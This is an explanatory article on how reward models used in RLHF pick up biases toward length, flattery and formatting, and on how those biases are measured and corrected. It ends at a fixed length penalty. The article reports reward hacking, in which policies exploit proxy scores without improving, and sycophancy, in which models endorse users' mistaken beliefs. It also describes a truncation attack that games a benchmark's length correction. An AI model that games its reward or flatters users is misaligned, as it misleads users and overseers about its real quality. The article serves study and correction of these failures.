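# Removing known biases from reward models: correcting for length, flattery, format and other named attributes

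## How reward models learn from preferences and pick up biases

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that reply. Developers of chat assistants need this estimate because a computer can't directly check whether a reply was helpful or well judged. People can compare two replies, though, so developers train the model to predict which one people will pick and then use its score in place of human judgments.

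The policy is the language model that writes the replies. Developers either train the policy to produce answers that score highly, which is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or select the best-scoring answers from an unchanged policy. Raters tend to prefer answers that are long, agree with the user or sound confident, and a reward model that predicts their choices well will reproduce those preferences. Both methods therefore encourage these traits as well as quality.

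An attribute is a measurable property of an answer, such as its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) or whether it agrees with the user. An attribute is spurious when it correlates with preferred answers in the data but doesn't make an answer better. Other attributes are partly informative. Length is the standard example, because the extra sentences in a longer answer sometimes contain a step or a warning that the reader needed and sometimes are padding.

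### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt, two answers to it and a label for the answer that a rater chose. To turn labels into scores, most of this work uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

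P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The difference in scores is the log-odds of preference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that A wins to the chance that it loses. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction.

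The reward model itself is usually a fine-tuned language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe in *ODIN*. For each pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Training therefore widens score gaps that agree with the labels, but labels that contradict a gap add a large loss. The gap settles where the predicted probability matches how often raters choose that answer. If raters pick one kind of answer over another 67% of the time, whatever their reasons, the loss is smallest at a difference of about 0.7.

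### Two ways to use the score

Best-of-N selection is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N optimises more strongly for that score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Left unchecked it would drift towards any text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

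average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting policy multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores higher than another by d, optimisation multiplies its relative odds by e^(d/β), so when β is small, even small differences in reward change the odds a great deal.

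*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

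A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can learn to score highly without giving them more of it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a policy was then optimised against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = a/(2b). In the reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but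 did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

### How length gets into the reward

Raters choose the longer answer more often than chance. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 identified annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Some of the longer answers were surely better, so the figure overstates the bias. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences over answers to clinical vignettes with ratings on safety criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the criteria that mattered for safety.

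A small bias in preference labels can become a large one in the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (assistant dialogues with automatically generated preferences). Always picking the longer answer matched the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the models' rewards correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. On RLCD, most of that correlation remained after the team balanced the pairs by length.

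Their explanation is that length is easy to detect and most other features are not. They tracked the reward model's margin on every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs with large margins were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A few easy examples thus appear to have had a disproportionate effect on the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes checking for this kind of amplification directly by measuring how strongly an attribute correlates with human choices and with the reward model's choices on the same altered answers. If the correlation is higher for the model, it relies on the attribute more than people do.

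Reinforcement learning then optimises the policy for this reward, including its biases. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the reward gain came with length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The gain among answers of similar length was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably inflated because that policy started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

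They also ran PPO with no learned reward, only a score for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators built on commercial language models preferred the results to the starting policy's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The simulated annotators may favour length, as the paper concedes, so the experiment is weak evidence that length made the answers better. It is stronger evidence that the learned rewards added little beyond what the length score achieved.

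These results are three years old and come from models that are small by present standards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026, *One Bias After Another*) still found length, flattery and overconfidence biases in five strong reward models, although several newer ones now penalize long answers.

Reward models can favour flattery as well as length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user signals a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection amplified the reward models' existing preferences, so as N grew, agreement with the mistake increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

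In their theory, U is the share of the policy's own answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in how often an attribute appears under best-of-N equals N times the covariance between the attribute and U^(N−1). For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for the answers with the highest scores, so the change depends mainly on whether the attribute is over-represented among those answers. An attribute could therefore have a small effect on the average reward and still appear in most of the selected answers.

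### Why more labels do not help

A large enough dataset averages out raters' random errors and biases that point in different directions. It doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, and raters as a group favor length enough that the extra tokens add 0.7 to the log-odds of preference. The longer answer then wins σ(0.7), or about 67%, of the time. With 1,000 labels on such pairs, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000,000 labels, it falls to about 0.05 points, but the estimate stays at about 67%. The extra labels only let the reward model estimate the 0.7 effect of length more precisely.

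More data brings the estimate closer to the raters' average behaviour, whatever that is. If their errors were pure noise, the longer answer would win half the time, and a million labels would bring the estimate very close to 50%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call error from a limited sample reducible and error from spurious correlations in the data irreducible in *Beyond Reward Hacking*.

The policy can favor the longer answer more often than the raters' 67%. Best-of-2 selection between these two answers always returns the longer one, because the reward model scores it higher. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.7/β). With β = 1, a policy that began by writing the two answers equally often would end up writing the longer one 67% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.2, the factor is e^3.5, or about 33, and the longer answer would appear 97% of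 the time.

Ferrara and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a bias whose size they set themselves. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated sixty annotators who, on average, favoured signatures with women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds, which means choosing them roughly seven times in ten when the answers are otherwise equal. The starting policy, a model with half a billion parameters, signed with a woman's name half the time. After DPO on those labels, it did so 96% of the time. With the real MultiPref annotators, DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens on that model and by 68 on one with 8 billion parameters. The size of the shift does not depend only on the strength of the bias in the labels, however. The same annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the policy used it.

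This is consistent with experiments in which more data helps, because their labels contain no shared bias. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gold model defines the true reward, so its labels cannot be biased relative to it, and every proxy improved with more data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar set-up and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until the limit on KL divergence binds. By that rule, going from 1,000 labels to a million raises the gain by about 40%. The pattern held when they added random noise to the labels, but random noise does not push labels in a consistent direction the way a shared preference for length does.

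A bias that raters share also differs from correlation between their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) separate the two in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which hypothesises that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the proposed effect. When 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Recruiting more groups makes up for the lost information, but a shift in the average judgement is the same whether or not the raters are independent. Even a shift from 50% to 53% in raters' preference for a response changes the reward difference by 0.12, and with β = 0.2 this changes the policy's odds by a factor of 1.8.

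It is also impossible to tell from the labels alone which part of the 0.7 is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising every annotator's bias towards an attribute, while lowering the attribute's true value by the same amount, leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged. Raters who overvalue length would therefore produce the same dataset as raters who correctly value long answers. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, the longer output was also the better one, by construction, in 99.3% of cases, and the raters picked the better output 66.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on those choices could fit them almost equally well by rewarding length or by rewarding quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same choices, at any sample size.

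The labels alone therefore can't settle the question, so in practice a person names an attribute and decides how much of its influence is unjustified. The goal is then to remove that part while keeping the information about quality in the labels. In the example, a corrected reward model would give the two equally good answers the same score, but would still score the longer one higher if its extra 100 tokens contained something the reader needed.

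## Deciding whether an attribute is spurious and measuring its influence

Before correcting a reward model for an attribute, a developer has to decide how much the attribute should affect the reward, then measure how much it does. Without the first step, the correction may remove influence that was justified. If the attribute was part of quality, the corrected reward is worse than the original.

Some attributes, such as typing three spaces after every full stop, have nothing to do with quality and should not affect the reward. Length is only partly spurious, since extra text is sometimes useful. The relevance of other attributes depends on the prompt. A table helps somebody compare five phones but doesn't belong in a letter of condolence. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an attribute on the prompt and the answer together, since the same recipe can be a helpful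 reply to a question about cooking and useless for one about history.

An attribute that is good on some prompts and bad on others usually needs a narrower definition before anyone corrects for it. For example, penalizing all agreement with the user would lower the scores of many good answers, because agreeing is appropriate when the user is correct. Endorsing a user's false belief is a better target because it is bad on nearly every prompt.

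### Confounders and mediators

One reason an attribute can be correlated with preferred answers is a confounder, which is a common cause of both the attribute and the preference. Suppose a strong model and a weak one wrote the answers in a preference dataset, and the strong one types triple spaces. Raters prefer its answers because they are more accurate, so triple spaces appear mostly in preferred answers. The confounder is which model wrote the answer, and deleting the extra spaces would change nothing that raters care about.

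A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If a writer adds 100 tokens containing a warning about a drug interaction, the warning is the mediator through which the extra length improves the answer. A reward model may detect such additions mainly by their length. If so, a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes the reward for the warning.

Lamparth and colleagues say that length reflects comprehensiveness, but also hedging, sycophancy and the padding that models produce when unsure. They define an attribute as spurious if average true quality doesn't change with it when the prompt and every other attribute on a chosen list are held fixed. Whether an attribute is spurious therefore depends on the list. If the list holds only length and flattery, length is not spurious, since longer answers tend to contain more useful content, but it may become spurious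 once the list also includes the number of correct and useful facts.

Applying the definition also requires knowing the true quality, which the labels alone don't reveal. Longer answers may win because a better model wrote them, because they contain more useful detail, or because they only look thorough. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) ruled out differences between writers by having GPT-4 compare answers from a single model, using 100 answers to each of three prompts. When the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The paper doesn't conclude that this is a bias, because the longer answers may have been more helpful. On two of the prompts, the preference rose smoothly with the length difference, while on the third it varied widely at small differences.

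Experiments that change an attribute and keep the content fixed can narrow the explanations further, but they can't determine what people should want. If raters like a warm closing sentence for its own sake, the developer of a companion app might keep the reward for it and the developer of a search tool might remove it, without either misreading the data. In medicine, developers can also use evidence beyond the preferences themselves. *Preferred, Not Safer* found that the negative association between preference and safety criteria held for both short and long case descriptions, which gives the developer of a clinical tool an independent reason to distrust the preferences. As Lamparth and colleagues note, anyone who targets an attribute for correction has declared it spurious.

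### How much information a longer answer carries

Whether length is spurious depends on what the extra words contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency and is by definition independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much the text adds to what the question already determines.

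In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a public test of chat models, in several styles, then judged each version against its own ordinary answers. Pasting the ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these answers won fewer than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details, with about as much information as the ordinary ones, also lost clearly. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise answers.

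Human judges agreed on the last point. In a study with 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry, detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and concise answers won 10.8%. When the team compared each answer with a reference of similar length, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. Matching the lengths roughly halved the detailed answers' margin above 50%, from 11.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

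Longer answers won more often, but only up to a point. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers within set word ranges and compared them with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of up to 200 words won 21% of the time, and the win rate rose to 71% for those of 600 to 800 words. It fell to 67% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words, although their measured information was still rising. They attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as less consistency.

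The evidence is limited because GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. Information also rose almost in step with length, so comparing detailed with concise answers can't separate a preference for information from a preference for length. The pasted answers do separate them, but threefold repetition is easy to notice, and subtler padding can succeed. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge chose an answer hundreds of words long, while people chose the shorter reference.

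Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten public reward models, and all ten ranked detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones. They read this as length bias, but the ordering alone is weak evidence of bias because people ranked the answers the same way. A developer needs to know how much the reward rises with length when the information stays the same.

### Baselines and correlations

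Five common measurements approximate that quantity increasingly well. The weakest is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer, which doesn't involve the reward model. This accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. If that share is 66% in some test set, a reward model that scores 70% there is only four percentage points more accurate than the rule.

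Singhal and colleagues report reward models with accuracies of 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, about 6, 10 and 17 points better than the length rule. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the longer reply was preferred in 52.9% of the 8,552 test pairs. A model trained to predict preferences was right in 64.7%, so it must have learned something besides length. An earlier check on 500 of the pairs found that rejected replies were longer on average, but a sample that size has a margin of error of about four points, too wide to detect a three-point tilt toward longer replies.

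A small lead over the rule doesn't prove that a reward model relies on length, because a model that ignores length could also score 70%. Correlating the reward with the attribute tests the model more directly. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* for 33 reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs. They pooled the answers to all prompts and computed the rank correlation between reward and length in characters. Its absolute value averaged 0.29 but varied widely between models.

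To treat such a correlation as bias, Huang and colleagues assume that the true difference in quality averages zero among pairs of answers with any two given lengths. In effect, they assume length is irrelevant to quality across the dataset, but the human comparisons in Hu and colleagues' study contradict this for answers that differ in detail.

Pooling also mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts, and the two can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts:

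| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Rewards | Rewards with 6 added to the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my router? | 100, 200, 300 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Summarise this contract | 500, 600, 700 | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |

Within each prompt, every extra 100 tokens adds 1 to the reward, so the correlation is +1. Across all six answers the correlation is −0.63, because the contract prompt gets longer answers and lower scores. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the model penalises length, and might add a bonus for long answers to correct it.

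The last column shows why the pooled correlation is unreliable even when its sign is right. Adding 6 to the score of every contract answer changes none of the model's choices, because only score differences within a prompt matter, yet it moves the pooled correlation from −0.63 to +0.99. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning also compare answers to the same prompt, so a policy can exploit only the within-prompt relationship. Lamparth and colleagues found that the pooled and within-prompt measures disagreed after a published correction had brought the pooled correlation close to zero.

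It helps to record the slope of reward against length as well as the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 shows that longer answers nearly always score higher, but not by how much, and the gain per 100 tokens determines how far optimisation pushes the policy. A distribution of slopes over prompts is better than one average, because the length preference varied so much between the three prompts in the GPT-4 experiment. A positive slope within a prompt may still be justified, since the longer answers may also be better.

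### Splitting accuracy by style

If a test set marks which answer is right, a developer can check how often the reward model finds it when the attribute points the right way and how often when it points the wrong way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this for AI judges of answers about images, and defines length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

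A positive value means the judge favours long answers, and a negative value means it favours short ones. In the earlier test set, where the better answer is longer in 66% of pairs, a reward model that is right on 80% of those pairs and 50% of the others has an overall accuracy of about 70% and a length bias of 30 points. A model that is right on 70% of each group has the same overall accuracy and no length bias.

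Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of pairs. The same paper varied the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was the wrong one. The judges were right more than 65% of the time at the original share of 32%, but did only slightly better than guessing at 50%.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *RM-Bench* around such splits. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. The errors can be small. In one example, the correct sentence says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and the wrong one with an extra clause at the end 4.66.

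Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy over the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy over the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the nearly 40 models in the original evaluation, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which means it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer in those domains.

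The 42-point drop from easy to hard measures the influence of style, while the normal score measures how well the model recognises a right answer when style doesn't indicate which answer is right. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct instead favoured the plainer answers, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. These scores are from 2024 and cover only models of that time.

A developer who wants to correct for length alone should look at the separate cells, because the easy and hard averages mix length with formatting. Comparing concise with detailed plain text isolates length fairly well, and comparing plain with Markdown text isolates formatting. However, in the chat part, the detailed wrong answers are about 15% longer than the detailed right ones.

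Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models with the policies trained on them with PPO. Scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks, while the correlation for RewardBench scores was 0.21. With only four reward models, the correlation of 0.55 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Rewriting the answer

An accuracy split still compares answers written in different styles, and it works only where the right answer is known. The most direct way to measure reliance is to change the attribute in an existing answer, keep the rest the same and measure how much the reward changes. In practice a language model does the rewriting, and it changes other things too. When GPT-4o is asked to alter only one feature of a film review, it nearly always corrects the spelling as well.

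RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), from Reber and colleagues, deals with this by rewriting twice. The rewriter takes an answer that has the attribute, produces a version without it, then rewrites that version to put the attribute back. RATE discards the original and compares the two rewrites, so both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter.

One of their examples measures the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should not matter. The original began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A single-rewrite estimate would therefore attribute a loss of 2.0 to the opening vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening "It", the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an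 effect of zero.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the single-rewrite estimate and a naive comparison of average rewards with and without the attribute both made the vowel's effect look increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and increased the share of positive reviews among the long ones in the sample. The naive comparison wrongly found a large effect of length, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

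Errors cancel only under two assumptions, and it is easiest to see what can go wrong by writing out the estimate:

estimated effect = true effect + (average rewriting error when adding the attribute − average rewriting error when removing it).

Here an error is the change in reward that comes from everything else the rewriter altered. The first assumption is that these side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo fixes satisfy it, but the side changes that come with length may not, because a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Suppose padding alone raises the reward by 0.3 and the added facts raise it by another 0.2. The double rewrite then estimates the effect of length as 0.5, and further rewriting can't separate the two. The second assumption is that the reward for side changes adds to the reward for the attribute.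 It fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in long answers than in short ones.

An attribute's average effect on reward also depends on which answers are averaged over. Removing the attribute from answers that have it can have a substantially different effect from adding it to answers that lack it. If a policy starts with short answers and might learn to pad them, the relevant test is to lengthen short answers.

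Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison had suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This fits Hu and colleagues' results if much of the reward for longer answers is a reward for the content that usually comes with them. The smaller effects don't show that the models are safe to optimise against, because training a policy favours whatever extra text scores best, while GPT-4o was only told to change the length.

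Two checks make a rewrite estimate more useful. Measuring other attributes, such as the number of facts or headings, in both versions shows which unintended changes did not cancel out. Asking people to compare the same two versions shows how much of the reward model's preference they share. If people favour the lengthened answers by 0.2 in log-odds and the reward model favours them by 0.5, the reward model overvalues them by 0.3, assuming people's preference is justified.

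## Subtracting an attribute from the reward score

When a developer knows that a reward model overvalues an attribute, the simplest correction is to adjust the model's scores without changing the model. The developer scores a sample of answers, fits a line or curve that predicts the reward from the attribute, and subtracts the prediction from every score. This needs no new labels or retraining, but it can subtract too much.

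### A worked example

Suppose every answer has a quality q and a length l, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, so each has variance 1. Longer answers tend to be better, and the correlation between q and l is 0.4. The reward model has learned

r = q + 0.5l.

The reward model is biased because it adds 0.5 for each standard deviation of length, whatever the quality. The developer can see the reward r and the length l but not the quality q.

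The slope of a regression of r on l is their covariance divided by the variance of l. The link between quality and length contributes 0.4 to the covariance and the bias contributes 0.5, so the slope is 0.9. Subtracting the fitted line leaves

r − 0.9l = q − 0.4l.

The subtraction removes the bias, but it also removes the 0.4 that length contributes as a real sign of quality. Of two equally good answers, the longer one now scores lower. If a warning makes an answer one standard deviation longer and 0.3 better, adding it lowers the score by 0.1. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.2 would multiply the odds of an equally good answer that is one standard deviation shorter by e², or about 7. A developer who checked only the correlation between the corrected score and length would think the correction had worked, because that correlation is zero.

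The corrected scores also correlate slightly less with quality, at 0.84/√0.84 = 0.917 compared with 1.2/√1.65 = 0.934 for the original reward.

The corrected score doesn't depend on how biased the model was. If the bias is b instead of 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.4 + b, and the subtraction always leaves q − 0.4l:

| Bias b | Correlation with quality before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
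| 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.917 |

The correction helps only if b is above about 0.59. It improves a badly biased reward model but damages one with little bias.

Subtracting 0.5l would leave q itself, with a correlation of 1.0. Regressing the reward on both quality and length would recover the 0.5 slope, and this requires measuring quality only on a small sample. RATE's double rewrites are another way to estimate it.

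### Fitting the effect with quality held fixed

Mathematics is a convenient place to try this because a program can check the final answer. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems. Their reward was the score from a frozen critic, a model that had learned in earlier training to predict whether a solution will be correct. The score falls with length. Over 16,384 solutions, it averaged 0.88 for the shortest tenth and 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14.

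Much of that fall is justified, because the long solutions were wrong more often. But the score still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 before the limit among correct solutions, and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. The team therefore estimated the effect of length by comparing correct solutions only with other correct ones, and incorrect solutions only with other incorrect ones. They used 512 checked solutions, sorted into ten length bands, with one offset for each band.

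The correction was not exact, because one offset per band can't fit both correct and incorrect solutions. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Optimisation then exploited the remaining correlation. The policy's solutions became 35% shorter without any subtraction, and 34% longer with the fullest subtraction in that comparison. The policy trained with the fullest subtraction rose from 21.2% to 29.2% on the AIME 2026 competition problems, then fell to 16.2%.

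A cut-off stopped the drift. The policy received a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it gained nothing by pushing a score further above the threshold. Solution length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 training steps. A cut-off suits tasks with right and wrong answers, but for open-ended writing it would discard most of the differences the reward model is meant to measure.

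### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction of this kind applies to an AI judge, not to a reward model. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and the win rate is how often it prefers the model's answers. Developers could raise that rate by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

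They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(m wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term), where

- model term = θ_m − θ_b, the general strength of each model
- length term = φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s), where s is the standard deviation of the length differences
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline.

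The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so going from 100 to 200 extra words matters less than going from 0 to 100. The team estimates γ_x from all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard together, then fits the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a model therefore leaves the earlier scores unchanged.

The next step is to set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for each instruction and take the average. This average still behaves like a win rate, in that a model compared with itself scores 50% and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%.

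In the worked example, the model and instruction terms are a crude substitute for q. They account for some models being better and some instructions being harder, differences that a regression on length alone would attribute to length. But if a model writes longer answers on the instructions where it has more useful content to give, the length term still includes some of the effect of quality.

Someone who knows the formula can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers all lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To counter this, they added a mild penalty on the size of φ, so that the fit attributes as much as possible to the model term before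 attributing anything to length. The penalty lowered the corrected win rate in the attack to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

To test how much wordiness could change the scores, they prompted models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The win rate of one GPT-4 Turbo model ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Two simpler corrections gave lower correlations. Averaging the win rate over cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter gave 0.95, and the truncation attack raised the averaged win rate by 41 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave a correlation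 of 0.96.

A high correlation across models can hide errors on particular kinds of answer. Hu and colleagues compared the corrected scores with human judgements of GPT-4 answers in three styles. Each figure is a win rate in per cent:

| Style of answer | People, ordinary reference | People, reference of similar length | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
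| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The correction made all three scores worse at predicting what people choose when they see the ordinary answers. For example, it predicted that people would choose concise answers 35.2% of the time, when they did so only 10.8% of the time. But the correction is meant to remove the effect of length, so a fairer comparison is with people who judged answers of similar length. The corrected score was closer to their choices than the uncorrected one for all three styles. It still put the quality-enhanced answers at 49.4%, when people preferred them 58.9% of the time at matched length. This looks like the overcorrection in the worked example, where an answer that is both longer and better loses some of the credit for being better.

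The score can also still vary with length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to obey word limits. Changing the limit moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful, but it is large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

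Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models. They divide each length difference by the total length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect of these features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They warn that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question includes the reasoning. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the regression.

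These regressions work for comparing models but don't carry over directly to a reward model. The AlpacaEval regression requires labels for which model wrote each answer and which instruction it was answering, and Huang and colleagues point out that a developer correcting rewards in general doesn't have those labels.

### A fixed length penalty

The oldest correction for rewards is to charge a fixed price for each token or character:

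corrected reward = r − α × length.

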